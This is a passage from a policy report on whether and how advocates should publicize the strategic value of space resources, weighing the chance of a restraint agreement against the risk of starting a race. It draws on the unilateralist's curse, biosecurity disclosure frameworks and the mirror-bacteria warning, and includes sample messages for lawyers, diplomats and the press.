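Keeping quiet about the value of space favours people who already know about it. They can obtain licences, buy up small companies and help write permissive rules while everyone else thinks the subject is science fiction. The article on early deals cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, but most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares. They sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, while a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

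Something similar could happen if a government sold the rights to an asteroid, or to a place close to the Sun, before it understood what they might be worth. Even giving everyone alive an equal share could fail in this way if people were free to sell their shares. The article suggests limiting how much of their future claim people can trade away, and cancelling deals that were clearly misguided at the time they were made.

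However, those who know the most are often also best able to race. SpaceX has rockets, and learning about Dyson swarms does not give a small country any. If SpaceX or the American government saw a coalition forming to restrict them, they might hurry to establish claims before the rules took effect. Knowledge protects those left out only if they can act on it, for instance by withholding chips, refusing to recognize a claim or voting for limits.

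Even so, the difficulty partly supports speaking out. SpaceX already has the ambition that publicity might inspire, and most of the governments that would learn something new can't race. The serious risk comes from actors that have the means but may not have thought of using them this way, such as China's space programme or a wealthy American rival of SpaceX. Those actors would also hear anything an advocate told the United Nations.

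Heads of state may learn how important space resources are even if nobody publicizes it. Forethought suggests that AI advisors could alert them during negotiations over the world after superintelligence. If so, keeping quiet now would only delay the news. Leaders might then hear it from advisors working for them alone, at a time when some of them could already act on it.

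## Deciding what to say, to whom and when

Even if silence only delays the news, an advocate has to judge whether speaking now would do more good than harm. A rough test, devised for this report, compares two effects of speaking. It raises the chance of a working restraint agreement by a, and that agreement is worth B. It also raises the chance of an early race by r, and that race does harm H. The advocate should speak if a × B is greater than r × H.

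### Trying out the test

Suppose a message makes an agreement 2 percentage points more likely and an early race 1 point more likely, and the race would do three times as much harm as the agreement would do good. The message's expected harm is then 1.5 times its expected benefit, so the advocate should keep quiet.

But part of each effect would happen even if the advocate said nothing. Most of those who could race already know about the prize or soon will, while most of those who might support an agreement don't know about it. If 70% of the race effect and 20% of the agreement effect would have happened anyway, the gain from speaking falls to 0.016B and the harm to 0.009B, so speaking does more good than harm.

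| Rise in chance of agreement | Share that would come anyway | Rise in chance of race | Share that would come anyway | H | Gain | Harm | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0% | 1 point | 0% | 3B | 0.020B | 0.030B | Silence |
| 2 points | 20% | 1 point | 70% | 3B | 0.016B | 0.009B | Speaking |
| 2 points | 20% | 1 point | 40% | 3B | 0.016B | 0.018B | Silence |
| 2 points | 20% | 1 point | 70% | 6B | 0.016B | 0.018B | Silence |
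| 1 point | 20% | 1 point | 70% | 3B | 0.008B | 0.009B | Silence |
| 2 points | 20% | 0.1 points | 0% | 3B | 0.016B | 0.003B | Speaking |

Doubling H or halving the agreement effect would reverse the result, and nobody knows either number to within a factor of two. The effect on the chance of a race is the least known, and a guess of 1 point could easily be ten times too high or too low. The agreement effect could even be negative. The L5 Society's talk of riches in space helped defeat the Moon Agreement, and a message that makes an agreement less likely fails the test no matter how much an agreement is worth.

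The harm from a race, H, depends on when the race starts. A state that hurried today could take some lunar sites and crowded orbits, which would do much less harm than a race between owners of self-replicating industry. An advocate also has to avoid counting the same harm twice, since much of the benefit, B, comes from preventing a later race.

Baseline awareness is easier to estimate, because companies and governments leave a record in their filings, speeches and budgets. It also varies the most between audiences. It's nearly complete at SpaceX and probably low in most foreign ministries, so an advocate should run the test separately for each audience and each message.

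A randomised survey could reduce some of the remaining uncertainty. Researchers could show people different versions of the message and ask whether their country should seek a treaty or a head start. About 400 people per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Ministers may react differently from the public, but a version that makes the public want a head start is a poor one to send to a minister.

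### When several people could each speak

An advocate who decides to keep quiet can't make others do the same. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this matters even if everyone means well. Suppose that publishing something would do harm, and that each of ten groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so someone publishes about 65% of the time.

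This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In the model, each group's estimate of the value of publishing equals the true value plus a random error, and the group with the highest estimate decides for everyone. If the true harm is as large as a typical error, the chance of publication reaches about 50% with only four groups.

These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently, but the few people who write about AI and space read the same posts and share most of their premises. If all ten groups made the same mistakes, the chance that someone wrongly publishes would be only 10%. But a colleague's second opinion would then give little protection, so an advocate should ask someone from outside the field, such as a former arms control negotiator.

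Talking to the other groups is the obvious remedy, but it takes time, the groups may not know of each other, and they may still disagree afterwards. When the dispute is about whether to share information, telling the other groups also does part of the harm that sharing it widely would do.

A group that can't consult the others can demand stronger evidence before it acts. It asks what it should believe if it were the only one in favour, as a sensible bidder allows for the chance that the highest bid is too high. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a group deciding alone should act on any positive estimate of the action's value. If four groups could act, each should do so only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

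The essay *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* works through a similar case, in which such groups should choose at random whether to publish. Suppose 15 groups each judge correctly 75% of the time. If every group published whenever it thought it should, a harmful idea would get out about 99% of the time. If each group that favoured publishing did so about 15% of the time, the essay's formulas give a 43% chance that a harmful idea gets out and an 18% chance that a useful one doesn't. A majority vote would make the wrong decision less than 2% of the time, whether the idea was harmful or useful.

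A vote among only those able to publish a model of a Dyson swarm would leave out every small state that silence might harm. Bostrom and colleagues see this problem and suggest that the vote might include everyone affected, but that is impossible for a secret because the voters would have to be told it.

Rules against acting alone can also silence people needlessly. If ten people agree to speak only when all of them approve, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will suppress a useful message about 65% of the time. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with security clearance would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites him and other dissenters, and argues that people who want someone to keep quiet should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule.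 Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may be more likely to remember dissenters who were right than those who were wrong.

The unilateralist's curse hardly applies to most of what advocates say about space. The size of the prize is already public in an American licence application, and one more group's silence won't change that. An unpublished engineering result is different, because only a few people have it and any one of them could release it irreversibly. An advocate should consult others before releasing such a result and accept being outvoted.

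### What biologists have learned about disclosure

Biologists have more practice with such decisions. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recommend thinking about hazards before the research starts, asking how much a result would help good and bad actors, and releasing it in the form that most disadvantages the bad ones. The effect of publishing a result depends on how much it adds to what people already have, so the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project is the most hazardous to publish.

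They also ask who might misuse a result. Sharing something easy to discover is fairly safe if the potential misusers are few and highly capable, since they already know it or soon will, but it may help them if they are numerous and unskilled. Only a few states and companies could attempt a space grab, so this rule favours openness about the general case. It is less reassuring about a capable actor that could easily have the idea but hasn't yet, as may be true of Chinese planners.

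The most troubling examples from Lewis and colleagues are calls for restraint that backfired. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and started its own programme. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one. Lewis and colleagues mention both cases only briefly and take them from other writers, but the cases show that attaching a proposal for restraint does not make a message safe.

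Secrecy has backfired too. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence, which limited who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually tested the bacteria, their results contradicted the claim. Stone's model is also unpublished, so an error in it could go uncorrected in the same way.

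*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), written for a RAND research centre, sets out a procedure for deciding what to disclose. Researchers fill in a short form before a project begins, a longer one within eight weeks of the start, and both again at the end. They score the likelihood and severity of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the scores into a recommendation. For a medium risk, the recommendation is to publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. Managers make the decision and can call in independent reviewers.

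That is roughly what Stone did when he published his range for the construction time but kept the model private. A better compromise would let a few outsiders check the work under a promise of secrecy. Forethought also hopes that AI systems will be able to verify sensitive information for one party without revealing it to another. Such a system could report whether Stone's model supports his range and disclose nothing else.

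The scoring grid would be a poor guide to what to say about space. Its designers admit that it puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box, and the chance that an essay starts a race probably falls in that range. A member of their expert panel also warned that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even if it is meant only for officials who need it. An advocate should therefore treat a private government briefing as a public release of the information.

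The best recent test of a public warning concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might not recognise them, and natural predators might be unable to digest them. In December 2024 a large international group of scientists, some of whom had spent years working towards making them, warned that someone could build them within 10 to 30 years. The group went public because well-meaning researchers would otherwise have carried on without knowing the danger, and anyone reckless enough to continue alone would have found the work extremely difficult.

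The warning changed behaviour quickly. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research showed it to be safe. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders have ruled out paying for such work and that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium. Nobody had imposed a moratorium more than a year after the warning.

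Advocates of space rules could copy much of this. The scientists spoke at least a decade early, published their reasoning in detail and asked for something that funders could do at once. But a mirror bacterium would endanger whoever made it, so learning about the danger gave people a reason to stop, while learning about the prize in space may make people want it. Biologists can also make misuse harder by withholding a method, but publicity about space mainly gives people a motive, which advocates cannot leave out.

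Computer security offers even less guidance. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and publishes once a fix is available. A race to claim space has no comparable fix, and the companies an advocate would warn first are among the most likely to join it.

### Content and detail

An advocate can lead with shared abundance, with the danger that one actor dominates everyone else, or with the arithmetic of a head start.

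Emphasizing shared abundance gives people a reason to want an agreement without suggesting that they have to hurry. It also fits Forethought's suggestion to promote very large projects, such as constellations of solar collectors, as international from the start. But a minister who hears only about abundance can leave the matter to a successor.

Advocates can use the danger of domination to explain why rules should come early. This argument works best on people who expect to be dominated. It becomes riskier when an advocate names a rival, because the advocate is then telling the audience that it is falling behind, and participants in the AI race experiment took more risks when they were behind. An advocate can instead say that no government or company, including the audience's own, should control the solar system.

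Negotiators need the arithmetic to set thresholds and inspection intervals, but it is also what a racer would most like to know. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone writes that a first mover would have about five times a rival's energy after some 36 years, and he gives an 80-fold cost of catching up. He meant both figures as warnings, but a founder could put them in a pitch to investors almost unchanged. An advocate who uses such numbers should state their conditions in the same sentence, so that anyone who quotes the numbers has to cut the conditions deliberately.

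Bostrom's *Information Hazards* also describes an "evocation hazard", in which a vivid account provokes reactions that the same facts in dry prose would not. An advocate might therefore write vividly about what everyone could share, but keep to dry prose when describing what one actor could take.

How much engineering detail to include is a separate choice. A capable developer sometimes needs only an idea, but anyone who could build self-replicating industry already knows about Dyson swarms or could easily learn about them, so a general description adds little. A tested design, a measured doubling time or a list of bottlenecks would add much more.

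Bottlenecks are the hardest to judge. Stone thinks a rare material needed for onboard computers, or argon for ion thrusters, might limit growth in space. Regulators would want to know which it is so they could put it under export control, but racers could use the same information to stockpile it. An advocate who found the answer could publish that such a bottleneck exists and discuss which one it is with export control officials in several countries, accepting that it may leak.

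An advocate might make the mistake of publishing only reassuring results. If every public study found that swarms were hard to build, and researchers were known to withhold studies that found otherwise, a careful reader would discount the public ones. Researchers could partly avoid this by announcing in advance which kinds of results they will keep private, whatever those results show.

### Audience and timing

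The best early audiences can help with an agreement but can do little in a race.

| Audience | What it could do for an agreement | What it could do in a race | What to lead with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space lawyers | Draft limits and find loopholes | Advise clients how to use the loopholes | The general case and the conditions for a lasting lead |
| Diplomats | Put limits on an agenda | Alert ministers and generals | A specific proposal and the danger of domination by anyone |
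| States without large space programmes | Vote, refuse to recognise claims, withhold chips | Very little | What they could lose, and shared abundance |
| Militaries | Detect cheating | Fund a head start in secret | How rivals could respond to a grab |
| Investors and space companies | Promise restraint, accept licence conditions | Pay for a head start | The chance that nobody will recognise early claims |
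| The public | Make restraint popular | Demand national leadership | Shared abundance |

Lawyers are a good first audience, because they can find faults in a proposal before its opponents do. States without large space programmes come next, because they have votes but are poorly placed to join a race for space.

Militaries are the hardest audience to decide about. They would run much of the monitoring that an agreement needs, but they are also trained to look for decisive advantages and can spend money secretly. An advocate gains little by approaching them before diplomats have something for them to monitor. But officials talk to each other, so briefing diplomats first would keep the message from militaries for months at best, and a message that would be dangerous for militaries to hear isn't safe to give to diplomats either.

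Timing affects both sides of the test, because as more people learn of the stakes on their own, an advocate does less harm by speaking, but an agreement also becomes harder to reach. For example, once someone had demonstrated a self-copying machine, an advocate could hardly make the race worse, but the machine's owner would have much more to lose from sharing.

Asking everyone to wait is unlikely to work. 80,000 Hours notes that serious delay can require an unrealistic amount of agreement, because companies want the profits and states worry about security. It suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property or settle disputes over it. A procedure for settling disputes is also safer to publicize than a ban, because it can be explained without mentioning how large the disputed prize might be.

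In the next few years, a good time to speak is just after someone else has publicized what could be gained in space, as SpaceX did in its application to the FCC. An advocate who responded to that application by proposing a limit would have added very little to the chance of a race and might have reached people who were looking for a response. Such a response has to be ready in advance, because journalists lose interest in a filing within days.

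### Sending a proposal with the message

Readers who learn about a danger but hear of no remedy have to think of their own, and getting a head start is an easy one to think of. In the seabed and Antarctic cases, agreements were more common when the people describing the riches also proposed restraint, although Japan's response to the Geneva Protocol shows that proposing restraint does not always work.

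The proposal should ask readers for something they can do this year. The mirror-life warning, for example, gave funders a sentence to add to their policies. A space lawyer could propose a cap on how much anyone may remove from one asteroid, and a government could state that it doesn't consider removing a whole asteroid a lawful use.

The wording also must not reward people who hurry. A limit that starts on a fixed date gives people a reason to make claims before then, much as the seabed moratorium may have encouraged countries to enlarge their zones. The proposal could instead include a clause that no claim made after the proposal's publication will count under the eventual rules. The clause would bind nobody until governments adopted it, but a lawyer would have to mention it to any investor considering paying for a claim.

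People who repeat the message will tend to mention the prize and leave out the proposal. The opening sentence should therefore state the proposal and give the size of the prize as the reason for it.

### One finding written three ways

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria addressed several audiences. They published a paper in the journal *Science* with a 300-page technical report, wrote a shorter article for health policymakers and spoke to newspapers. An advocate could do the same with the finding that a leader's final share of space resources depends on how its head start compares with the doubling time. The drafts below are illustrations written for this report.

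A technical paper might put it like this:

We model two producers whose plants start at the same size and double in size over a time d. The second producer starts after a delay of L. If both keep what they claim, the first ends with a share of 2^(L/d) / (1 + 2^(L/d)), which is 67% when L equals d and passes 99% when L is about 6.6 times d. We do not estimate d. The result does not hold if the second producer copies the first, starts with a larger plant or contests the first producer's claims.

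Few people would read the paper, and those who did could check it. A planner could learn from it that shortening the doubling time is as valuable as starting early, but an engineer who could act on that would already know it. The main risk is that someone quotes the 99% figure and leaves out the rest. Journals rarely ask for policy proposals, so the authors would have to add one to the abstract themselves.

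A briefing for diplomats needs less mathematics and something to agree to:

> States should agree now that nobody may remove more than a tenth of any celestial body until rules for sharing are in force. This would not hinder today's programmes. If machines in space can one day build more of themselves, a country that starts a year late might end up with a third of the resources, or far less. No government can be sure today that it would not start late.

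This version relies on uncertainty about who will lead, so it might persuade both large and small countries. It would work least well in Washington, where officials who know about the American lead in launch may feel fairly sure they won't be late. The advocate could add for them that one company holds most of that lead and that a rival whose machines double faster could overcome it. Even so, some officials would read the briefing as advice to start a year early, probably without the advocate ever learning of it.

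A newspaper article might begin:

Researchers want governments to agree on how to share the solar system's sunlight and minerals before anyone can take them. Even a tiny part of the Sun's output could make everyone on Earth much richer. Under the plan, companies could keep mining small amounts, but none could take a whole asteroid for itself.

This could reach far more people than the other two, and it leaves out the arithmetic. But an editor, not the advocate, writes the headline, which is all that most people will see. The editor may well choose something like "First to space could own the Sun", which is more exciting than the article and contradicts the best estimates.

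The New York Times (2024) covered mirror bacteria in fairly frightening terms, quoting an immunologist who said "all bets are off" if the cells evolve. But it also reported that Dr. Adamala and her colleagues had given up their work on mirror cells, so readers learned about the danger and the researchers' restraint in the same article. The equivalent for space would be a launch company or mining start-up that promised not to claim more than a small part of any asteroid. An advocate who obtained even one such promise before talking to journalists would have a much safer story to offer.

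### Signs that publicity is backfiring

Before speaking, an advocate should decide what would count as failure. In Ireland's article, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe makes a similar demand about mirror life. When people tell her it's too early to act, she asks what the signs of that are and wants someone to be responsible for watching for them.

Watching only works with a record of how things stood before. Companies and officials were hurrying into space long before anyone campaigned about Dyson swarms. Stone's essay mentions that two firms, Karman+ and AstroForge, had already raised tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids. Another such investment would prove nothing. These changes would be more worrying:

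- A government strategy gives the size of space resources, or the permanence of an early lead, as a reason to move faster. Until now, officials have cited lunar sites, prestige and a trillion-dollar market.
- A company asks for rights that make sense only for very large projects, such as a whole asteroid or a band of orbits close to the Sun.
- A country passes a mining law that removes limits, or one that rewards whoever files first.
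- Start-ups tell investors that whoever builds self-replicating machines first will keep the solar system.
- An industry group begins to campaign against limits that nobody has yet proposed to a government.

Distinctive wording or figures can show where an idea came from. If a defence strategy repeated Stone's mistaken 700-million-fold figure for energy, the figure's source would be fairly clear. Without such a trace, advocates will rarely know whether a new law resulted from their campaign, cheaper rockets or a rival's actions.

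Trying to withdraw the message would probably make things worse. As Bostrom notes, an adversary who sees someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable, and the British government turned a rather dull spy memoir, *Spycatcher*, into a bestseller by trying to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public quarrel over whether to release something advertises it.

An advocate can still stop repeating the arithmetic and talk about why a grab might fail. Followers can copy, outspend or refuse to recognise a leader, and even Stone and his colleagues now think a decisive lead from shutting others out is unlikely. In the two-player model, players have more reason to hold back when they expect a lower chance of keeping the prize. These points are true, and an advocate who included them from the start won't seem to be changing the story.

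The response can also depend on which sign of a race appears. If a company files for a very large claim, an advocate can ask the regulator for strict launch deadlines and ask other governments to object on the record. If start-ups promise investors the solar system, a published legal opinion that such claims may be worthless could make it harder for them to raise money. If a government begins to hurry, its rivals will want to know what it is building. An exchange of launch notices and visits may then be easier to obtain than a treaty on sharing, and would do more to calm the rivals.

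A secret programme would produce almost none of these signs. The only hint might be that some engineers had stopped publishing work on self-copying machines.
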